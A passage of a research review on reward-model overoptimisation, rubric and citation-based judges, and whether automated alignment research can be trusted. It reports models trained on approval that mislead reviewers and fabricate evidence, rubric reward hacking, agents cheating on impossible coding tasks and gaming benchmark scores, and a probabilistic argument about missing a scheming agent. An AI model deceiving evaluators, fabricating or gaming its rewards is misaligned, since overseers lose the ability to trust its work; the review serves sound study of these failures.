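A high correlation between a judge's scores and quality does not protect against the effects of optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model gives one of three answers and the judge overvalues a feature of the rarest one.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Judge's score |
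|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.88 across the model's ordinary output, a correlation that would be outstanding for a referee. The expected quality of a single draft is 0.74. When the judge picks the best of four, expected quality rises to 0.84, because the judge prefers A to B and C is rare. With 20 drafts it falls back to 0.73, and with 100 it falls to 0.47, because C is then almost always among the drafts and the judge always picks it.

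Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in real models. They needed far more verdicts than people could supply, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the gold model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

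R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the output has moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

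Gao and colleagues prove that normally distributed noise alone can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to drafts unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The number of verdicts limits how much optimisation can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gains fitted the predicted curve closely. The fit remained good when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns, and in theory doubling the gain means raising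 the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to about a trillion.

Both studies treat the large model's verdicts as the truth, so they measure only how far a small model can go wrong in copying a large one. If the human judges shared a bias, the large model would reproduce it and neither study would detect it.

### Training on human approval

Testing whether people themselves can be misled requires tasks with right answers that the judges can't easily check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions about long stories and programming problems. They trained models using rewards that imitated human approval, then paid people to judge the answers, with larger bonuses for correct judgments. The judges had ten minutes to assess a program and three minutes to assess an answer about a story that would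 take most people about fifteen minutes to read.

| | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the answers were hardly more accurate. The story model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests the judges tried. The programming model also made fewer of the mistakes judges usually look for. Training on reviewers' approval of AI safety research could likewise leave the errors reviewers miss.

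However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and it never gave the reward model the story. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept the general worry that training on human feedback rewards models for misleading people.

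The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor the reward model can check the facts. Fuzzy work is sometimes like that. For example, a referee cannot look up whether a research plan will succeed.

Other evidence points to a conflict between approval and truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts Sharma and colleagues' finding that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. OpenAI's sycophantic update showed that this can affect a released product. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025).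 A 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey, with another AI model as the juror. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the study gives the clearest count of fabrications. Apart from correct formatting, the models were rewarded only for making the juror more confident of guilt. Against a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with persuading the juror, so the model could have improved honestly, but the reward did not favour honest argument over fabrication.

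Penalising fabrication, combined with guidance and examples of honest persuasion, gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. But someone has to spot the fabrication to penalise it. Wei and colleagues could do this by comparing each claim with the list of evidence, but that is rarely possible for an essay or a research plan. The juror was a model, so the experiment doesn't show how easily people would have been fooled.

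### Rubrics as rewards

Developers increasingly replace an overall verdict with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each task. An AI "verifier" checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are an example.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions. They compared a weak verifier with a strong one, using a panel of three leading AI models as the reference. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak verifier newly credited early in training, and 65% later. For example, the weak verifier accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, or that mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. With the strong verifier, the figure stayed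 between 15% and 21%.

A better verifier didn't solve the problem, because the rubric was also flawed. Judges who had the medical rubric preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the original on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
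|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they would struggle to list every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. The model therefore wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

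The judges without a rubric were also AI models, so they may all favour short answers in a way a doctor wouldn't. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain as a preference for short answers, though it also depends on these models' judgments. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests one remedy, randomly omitting some criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. This makes the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for studying how exploitation begins, in which researchers plant known biases in the verifier and observe how the model learns to exploit them.

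### When AI makes a cue cheap

Judges can lose accuracy even if nobody trains a model on their verdicts. In the lens model, a cue such as clear writing is useful only while it correlates with quality. Suppose 30% of submitted papers are good, and 80% of good papers but only 20% of poor ones are clearly written. A clearly written paper is then good 63% of the time. If AI helps authors write 95% of both kinds clearly, that figure falls to 30%, the same as for all submissions, so clear writing no longer helps a referee identify good papers.

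In theoretical computer science, AI has weakened a much stronger cue. Solving an important open problem used to show that the authors understood it. AI tools now make it much easier for authors to solve such a problem without understanding it or why it matters, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences. In August 2026 the computer scientist Uriel Feige wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major conferences, was becoming more common.

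For its 2027 conference, STOC adopted experimental rules:

- Each author can appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so that authors have to stand behind them.
- Authors, reviewers and committee members may all use AI, and the committee expects them to disclose it.
- At least one author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the paper.

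The video is meant to replace the lost cue with one that is harder to fake. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI for the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. They are told to ignore production quality, which AI can also make easy to achieve.

An author could still memorise an AI-written script, since nobody asks questions during a recording. Live questions would be a better test, but would take far more of the reviewers' time. The video also tests the author more than the paper, because a correct proof is still correct even if its author can't explain it. That matters less to STOC than it would to a journal, because STOC is a conference and wants speakers who can answer questions about their results.

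The limit on submissions also restricts optimisation against the reviewers. If a weak paper has a 5% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, an author who submits five such papers has a 23% chance of getting at least one accepted. With 20 papers, the chance is 64%. For 2027, ICLR also introduced a limit of 20 papers per author, or one for authors new to the major conferences in its field.

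Caps on individual authors don't stop the total from growing. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. There might have been more without the rules. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help reviewers choose better papers.

### Keeping a weak judge useful

A developer can limit the damage by choosing among only a few drafts, because the winner will then usually resemble ordinary work, on which the judge has shown some skill. In the example with three possible answers, four drafts were better than one and far better than 100. The best number depends on the judge's errors, so the developer has to find it by testing. *Whether or Where?* (2026) does this with cases held out from training. For work without right answers, a developer could ask a slower and more careful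 panel to rate the winners from 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts, and choose the number after which the panel's ratings stop rising.

Collecting fresh verdicts during training also helps, because the judges then see the kind of work the model has begun to produce. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k. Going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to sixteen. Fresh verdicts correct the reward model's errors in predicting the judges' verdicts, but they don't correct a bias that all the judges share, such as overvaluing polish.

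Held-out checks can show when to stop training. In the medical experiment with the weak verifier, the model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The training reward was still rising, so it didn't reveal the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar stopping point without outside judges. They took the answers the model wrote when it could see the rubric and measured how likely it was to write them with the rubric hidden.

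A held-out check works only while nobody optimises against it. A developer who trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the check is optimising against it, through another best-of-100 selection. The check is most useful if the developer uses it rarely and the people carrying it out don't share the training judges' tastes.

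## Models trained to imitate expert judgment

A single expert's judgment is noisy, but a field's records pool thousands of expert decisions. Referees and an editor approved each article in a leading journal, and each citation reflects a researcher's choice of what to build on. Several groups have trained language models on such records, hoping that a model can learn a field's standards even though nobody in the field can fully explain them or apply them consistently.

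Training a model on a journal's decisions extends Goldberg's method, which copied one clinician at a time, to a whole field. The model won't copy rejections that were bad luck, because they follow no pattern. But if the referees always reject good papers that use an unfashionable method, the model will learn to reject them too.

### Predicting journal tiers

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested the idea in eight fields. They sorted each field's journals into four prestige tiers and had a language model condense recent articles into "pitches" of 120 to 150 words. Each judge then assigned each pitch to a tier. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that published the article, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

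Management was the only field with human judges: 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who rated about eight pitches each, and 174 junior researchers. Four language models were fine-tuned on 4,479 other management pitches labelled with their tiers.

| Judge | Correct tier, out of 120 pitches unless stated |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading models without fine-tuning | 31.1% |
| Average junior researcher | 31.7% |
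| Average editor | 36.2% |
| Majority of junior researchers (103 pitches without a tie) | 40.8% |
| Majority of editors (89 pitches without a tie) | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The best fine-tuned model in management was small enough to train in about an hour on one processor. In the other seven fields, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

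The editors hardly agreed on exact tiers (kappa = 0.047). Their agreement was higher on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.307), which is close to the average ICC for a single journal reviewer. They shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but set different cutoffs between tiers. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which editors would be right.

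Counting only exact matches can hide how well a judge ranks pitches. An editor who ranked every pitch perfectly but was always one tier too harsh would get only the bottom tier right and score 25%, the same as guessing. Gong and colleagues also had models compare two pitches from different tiers. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 put 84.3% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 76.0% without fine-tuning and 74% to 79% for three other untuned models. The untuned models could therefore already order most pairs correctly, and a large part of what fine-tuning taught was where the field sets the boundaries between tiers. The editors didn't take the pairwise test, so it is unclear how far behind they would have been.

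The editors also had a different task from the fine-tuned models. The survey asked them to rate the quality of the idea, while the models had learned to predict the journal's tier. An editor who thought a top journal had published a dull idea would be marked wrong for rating it low. The pitches left out the results and most of the methods, which strongly affect where an article is published, and the typical editor spent less than two minutes on each pitch. The study therefore doesn't show that the models would do an editor's job better than editors.

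It also doesn't quite show that they can judge untested ideas. Authors write their introductions after they know the study's results, and some of that knowledge remains in the pitches. In one sample pitch, the study's stated key contribution is revealing the "dark side" of being motivated by one's family.

The models may also be recognising topics. *Leadership Quarterly* is in management's third tier, for instance, so a model could learn to put pitches about leadership there. The sociology journals included some on tourism and hospitality, and the lowest tier was partly meant for journals that don't really belong to the field. Gong and colleagues reply that untuned models would do better than chance if surface cues were enough. But an untuned model hasn't seen which topics go with which tier, and fine-tuning would teach it that. Comparing articles on the same topic from different tiers would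 be a better test.

### Untuned models as referees

Without such training, language models tend to judge work too leniently. Six of the 11 leading models never put a management pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same leniency with 1,099 machine learning proposals, reconstructed from ICLR submissions and labelled using the reviewers' soundness scores. With a standard prompt, one untuned model caught only 5.4% of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound.

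A lenient judge can still rank proposals usefully. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had medium-sized models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The average correlation between a model's scores and the experts' mean scores was 0.22. The best model, which read only titles and summaries, reached 0.33, a little over half the correlation between reviewers. The models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.34) than with the experts' scores, so the models seem to share tendencies that the experts don't have.

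### Citations as a reward

A model that has learned to judge ideas can also be used to train another model to propose them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both models in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*.

1. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as the better one.
2. They trained a "judge" model to read both titles and abstracts and pick the more cited paper.
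3. They gave a second model, the "thinker", a highly cited paper from 2025 and had it write eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract.
4. The judge compared each idea with the other seven. An idea's reward was the share of these contests it won.
5. Reinforcement learning made the thinker more likely to write ideas like the winners, and the process continued over 4,000 papers.

The larger judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if the judge gave it with the papers in both orders. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any special training, so the trained judge's lead could easily be chance. The pairs were fairly easy, because one paper always had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after the period its training data covered.

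Tong and colleagues tested for some of the shortcuts that Gong and colleagues had not ruled out. They compared papers linked to the same computer scientist and, separately, papers on closely similar topics. Training raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both tests, so the judge has learned more than which topics and research groups are popular.

The evidence about the thinker is much weaker. After training, its ideas beat those of its untrained version for 81.5% of the test papers, but the only evaluators were three other language models. They were given the same prompt as the judge during training, which was to predict which paper would have more citations. No human expert compared the ideas, and nobody tested them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that without experiments, the evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

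Most of the improvement didn't depend on citation data either. When Tong and colleagues used a judge that hadn't been trained on citations, the thinker still won 73.0% of the time. Two equally good models would each win 50%, so about three-quarters of the gain came from training against any language model's preferences.

Some of those preferences have little to do with science. In one published example, an evaluator preferred the trained thinker's idea partly because it was "better-branded". The abstract of that idea also claims that the new method improved results in mathematics and coding, although nobody had run it. The untrained thinker invented results too. A strong result in the published abstracts used to train the judge is usually evidence that an idea worked, but a proposal can include one without any experiment. A judge that rewards such claims therefore makes over-optimisation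 more likely.

Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's standard of taste, but Hume trusted only a few qualified judges. A citation count includes citations from anyone who publishes, whatever their reason for citing the paper.

Rasool, Huang and colleagues' *ReviewGuard* (2026) used citations to correct a model that had first learned from reviewers. They tested it on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, the model's ratings correlated with citations at 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the reviewers' ratings. But an editor can't know in advance which papers will be in the top 1,000, and for all 2,365 the model's correlation was 0.612. The reviewers' correlation also looks doubtful, because they gave the most cited tenth of the 1,000 papers an average rating of 5.3 and the least cited tenth 5.1, and a correlation of 0.49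 should produce a much larger difference. Rasool and colleagues call citations a noisy measure of attention and suggest using the model's score only as an optional flag for editors.

### Matching what researchers do next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a field's record in another way, testing whether AI proposals resemble what researchers went on to do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, using only literature published by the end of 2025. Another model then compared the proposals with papers from 2026, separately on problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution.

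Papers from the same area don't match one another closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used the match among the 2026 papers as the human baseline. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that baseline on the literature they cited and 18% on their ideas. Each set had only 300 proposals, compared with 1,136 to 5,188 papers per area, but the match improved only slightly when two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were papers.

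The models chose the same problems as researchers far more often than the same approaches. One shared problem was the slow loading of a large model's components. The researchers retrained the network to reuse components it had recently used. One AI proposal was to leave the network unchanged and add a system to predict which components it would need next.

A proposal that matches no paper could still be a good idea. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. The table gives average ratings out of 100.

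| | 2026 papers | AI proposals that matched a paper | AI proposals that matched none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 63 | 59 | 58 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 66 | 61 |
| Expected success | 71 | 54 | 47 |
| Overall rating | 49 | 39 | 38 |

Reviewers rated the unmatched proposals lowest, especially on expected success, so there is little sign that the models had found good ideas that researchers had overlooked. But the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals differed by only about one point, and each group had just 48 proposals. The reviewers also correctly guessed that a proposal was AI-written 86% of the time, so the review was only partly blind. The papers had an advantage too, since researchers seldom publish ideas that fail.

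The number of human ideas a model matched was a poor guide to the quality of its own. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest and got the highest rating, 46.9. Training a model to match future papers might therefore reward something other than good ideas.

### When the outcome is a fact

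Journal tiers and citations are still opinions, even when many people contribute to them. A model can instead learn from experimental results, which are facts, so a judge can be wrong about them.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well people and models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could also look up papers was right 64.4% of the time. It did almost as well on unpublished ideas (63.6%), whose results it couldn't have read. This is one of the better reasons to think a model could learn something useful about which ideas will work, because the experts who rated research ideas for Si and colleagues also predicted poorly how AI ideas would turn out.

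*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports an even larger improvement. Fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1% on the same kind of question. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the original model was probably failing to give usable answers, and part of the gain may come from fixing that.

In neuroscience, language models also beat human experts at predicting results, according to *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Both the models and the experts were right more often when they were confident.

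*SciPredict* (2026) covers experiments in the natural sciences. Some models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but the experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered predictable without running the experiment and 5% of those they considered unpredictable. An expert who can tell when an experiment is necessary may be more useful to a laboratory than a model that is right slightly more often.

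Newer tests make it less likely that models already know the answers. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) hides the results of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine until the model commits to a prediction.

Predicting a result is only part of judging research, however. A model may correctly predict that a method will improve a benchmark score by two points without being able to judge whether the improvement is important. It can learn to predict results from experimental records, but it still needs people's opinions to learn which results matter.

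### Inherited bias and fashion

Wennerås and Wold found in 1997 that women applying for the Swedish fellowships had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. Sandström and Thelwall used the same applications, but they removed applicants' personal information and didn't train their models on the scores. If someone did train a model on the scores, and the text gave any clue to the applicant's sex, marking women down would help the model predict the scores more accurately.

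Fashion is harder to remove because it is part of what the record measures. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020, it classified 46.7% of the recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. It also put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. Regular retraining can correct for this, but it can't help much with ideas that start new lines of research, because few past successes resemble them. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

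Using the model could make this worse. If journals used it to screen submissions, the next model would learn from a record the first had helped create. Luck would also become harder to average out, because the model treats citations gained from an early lead the same as citations gained on merit.

Authors could also optimise against the model. Gong and colleagues estimate that their smallest model scores 100 pitches for about a tenth of a cent. An author with access to it could test thousands of versions of a pitch, far more than a human editor would agree to read, and submit the highest-scoring one.

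### Consistency, audits and confidence

These models can be more consistent than a panel, because they can give the same text the same score every time. The fine-tuned management models also agreed with one another far more than the editors did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.60, though partly because they had learned from the same labels.

Models are also much easier to audit than human reviewers. A funder could change an applicant's apparent sex or institution in 10,000 applications and see whether the model's scores change. It could not do this with human reviewers, who would get tired or notice the changes. Auditors find only the biases they think to test for, but they can measure how large those biases are and check whether a correction has worked.

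The strongest practical argument for using these models is that they can pass uncertain cases to people. Across the eight fields, the fine-tuned models were right about 94.6% of the time, on average, on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. The editors' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

The models' confidence was least informative in management, where it was only slightly higher when they were right than when they were wrong. All four management models agreed on 51 of the 120 pitches and were right on only 71% of those. The confidence is also in the predicted journal tier, so high confidence that a top journal would publish an article can be justified even if the article's conclusions are false.

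Gong and colleagues suggest using models' confident predictions to fast-track or reject work, so that human reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Sandström and Thelwall describe a more cautious process at La Caixa, a Spanish funder. Language models score the proposals, and two experts take a quick look at the lowest-scoring ones. La Caixa rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also judge it weak, and all the others get three full reviews. This has saved only a small number of reviews so far, but the models can't reject a proposal by themselves, and an applicant who fools them gains only a full review by experts.

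## Expert judgment as a check on automated alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Some AI companies hope to hand much of this work to AI agents, because human researchers may not keep up once AI speeds up the development of more capable systems. People would then have to decide whether to trust the agents' research on the safety of the next AI system.

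Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that people could be catastrophically wrong in deciding whether to release a new AI agent, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. In the plan they examine, one generation of agents helps to study the next. The resulting overall safety assessment estimates the probability that the new agent is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is low enough, the developer releases the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. A mistake in one assessment could therefore carry over into all the later ones.

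### The argument premise by premise

1. Safety assessments depend on fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.
2. Training agents on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss.
3. These errors are correlated across papers, so a large body of research can look much stronger than it is.
4. Developers may discover a wrong assessment only after releasing a dangerous system, when it is too late to correct it.

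If all four are true, a developer could be confident that a system is safe when it isn't.

The first premise rests on the fact that nobody can safely test an advanced agent by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the real agent. Even tasks that look well defined involve such judgments. For example, an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for. The evidence that human judgment is flawed here is mostly historical, such as physicists' former belief in the aether. It shows that a whole field can be wrong, but not how often alignment researchers make mistakes.

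The second premise can hold even if AI research gets better. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 20 have an error that reviewers catch and 10 have an error they miss. Training on the reviewers' verdicts removes 18 of the errors they catch and none of the errors they miss. Only 12 flawed papers remain, but reviewers miss the error in 10 of those 12, compared with 10 of 30 before training. The research would get worse only if training also created new errors that reviewers miss, which could happen if it rewards polish at the expense of substance.

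Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be hard to spot. Agents can make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can also produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Today's examples are less worrying because they are easier to catch. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, but its developer noticed the cheating and so could measure it.

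The fourth premise sets alignment apart from most of science, where later experiments often expose mistakes. It applies less to today's systems, whose misbehaviour is often obvious, than to future systems that could hide their misbehaviour or do irreversible harm.

Independent checks before release could partly make up for the missing feedback. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for such checks in ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. However, only one person coded the papers. The count also probably understates how much checking eventually happens, because a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do.

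### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the third premise with ten hypothetical papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, so anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which a harmless agent always passes. A scheming agent passes half the time if the paper's assumption is right and every time if it is wrong. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a scheming agent passes a single test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

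If the ten papers rest on ten unrelated assumptions, a scheming agent passes all the tests with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. If they all rest on the same assumption, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.10. Writing p for this probability, the chance that an agent that passed every test is scheming is

0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8)

| Papers, all favourable | Chance of scheming if the assumptions are unrelated | Chance of scheming if the papers share one assumption |
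|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the real risk is about 40 times what a reader would calculate by treating them as independent. No paper contains a mistake, and the uncertainty stated in each is accurate, so an expert who reviewed them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Another 90 papers of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk. Research that cut the chance of the shared assumption being wrong from 10% to 1% would lower the risk after ten papers from 2.5% to about 0.3%.

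Some shared assumptions are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may go unnoticed because the agents that wrote the papers have the same training and the people who reviewed them have the same biases. A developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but the result would depend on the agent's judgment of which papers matter. The developer could also draw a network showing which conclusions depend on which assumptions. This makes it possible to calculate how the evidence combines, but only for the assumptions that somebody thought to include.

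### Starting with research that experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. In some of it, researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model lies in a test. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers can check theories with experiments and formal proofs. Conceptual research, such as an argument about how future systems might behave, is the hardest to evaluate. Experts can only think about it and argue, and in similar fields, such as philosophy, they often keep disagreeing.

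Carlsmith expects developers to be able to automate experimental alignment research before conceptual research. They could then use that automation to run huge numbers of experiments on how to oversee the conceptual work. This isn't circular, because developers could automate conceptual work without first doing much of it, just as they could build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics.

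Agents can already do some of the alignment research that is easiest to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, out of small models. Each method was scored on benchmarks, including one the agents never saw, which tested whether improvements carried over to new cases. For all ten faults, models trained with the best methods did better on that hidden benchmark than models without this training.

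Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But the agents also did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. Experts' judgment about which ideas to try seems to add little when a benchmark can measure what works.

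People still had to choose the faults and the benchmarks. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. They warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

Carlsmith accepts that the safety assessment is itself partly conceptual research, since someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how much conceptual research developers must get right before they have automated researchers they can trust. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can reach that point mostly through experiments. Bowkis and colleagues think that the experiments also require hard judgments throughout.

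### Judging the process as well as the output

An expert can evaluate a piece of research directly or evaluate the process that produced it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a good story. The same story from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a manager can rely on a code review that catches only innocent mistakes if there is good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding bugs.

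Evidence about the process matters most when experts can't judge the output well. Suppose researchers can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will do well on the third. They can also study the model's internal workings for signs of deception.

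Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers can't confirm that good performance carries over to a task they can't evaluate. For example, researchers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could predict their results very well and still design useless tests. Carlsmith acknowledges that a scheming model could also behave well on every task it expects people to check. Process evidence therefore helps most once researchers have separate evidence that the model isn't scheming.

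### Whether checking is easier than producing

People can often check work they couldn't have produced. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct, and a mathematician can follow a proof that took its author years. Carlsmith adds that anyone who believes human researchers could solve alignment by themselves must also believe they would recognise a solution. But this shows only that they could recognise a solution written by people. Researchers usually have good reason to think their colleagues are trying to get the right answer, but they may have less reason to think so of a model trained to win approval.

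The difficulty of checking a safety argument also depends on the verdict. An expert can reject the argument after finding one serious flaw, but to approve it, they must be confident that there are none. Suppose an argument rests on 50 separate judgments, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that the expert misses. The chance of at least one missed error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Not every error would change the conclusion, but an expert who is very good at checking each step could still be a poor judge of the whole argument.

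Reviewers of papers and grants seem better at rejecting bad work than at picking out good work, and the same may be true of alignment researchers. Wrongly rejecting a safe system wastes time and money, but wrongly approving a dangerous one could be irreversible, so the weaker skill, picking out good work, matters more here.

### How far alignment researchers agree

Alignment researchers barely agree about which AI-written research proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety for a benchmark of research judgment. Each of 135 proposals was scored by four of the researchers, who worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

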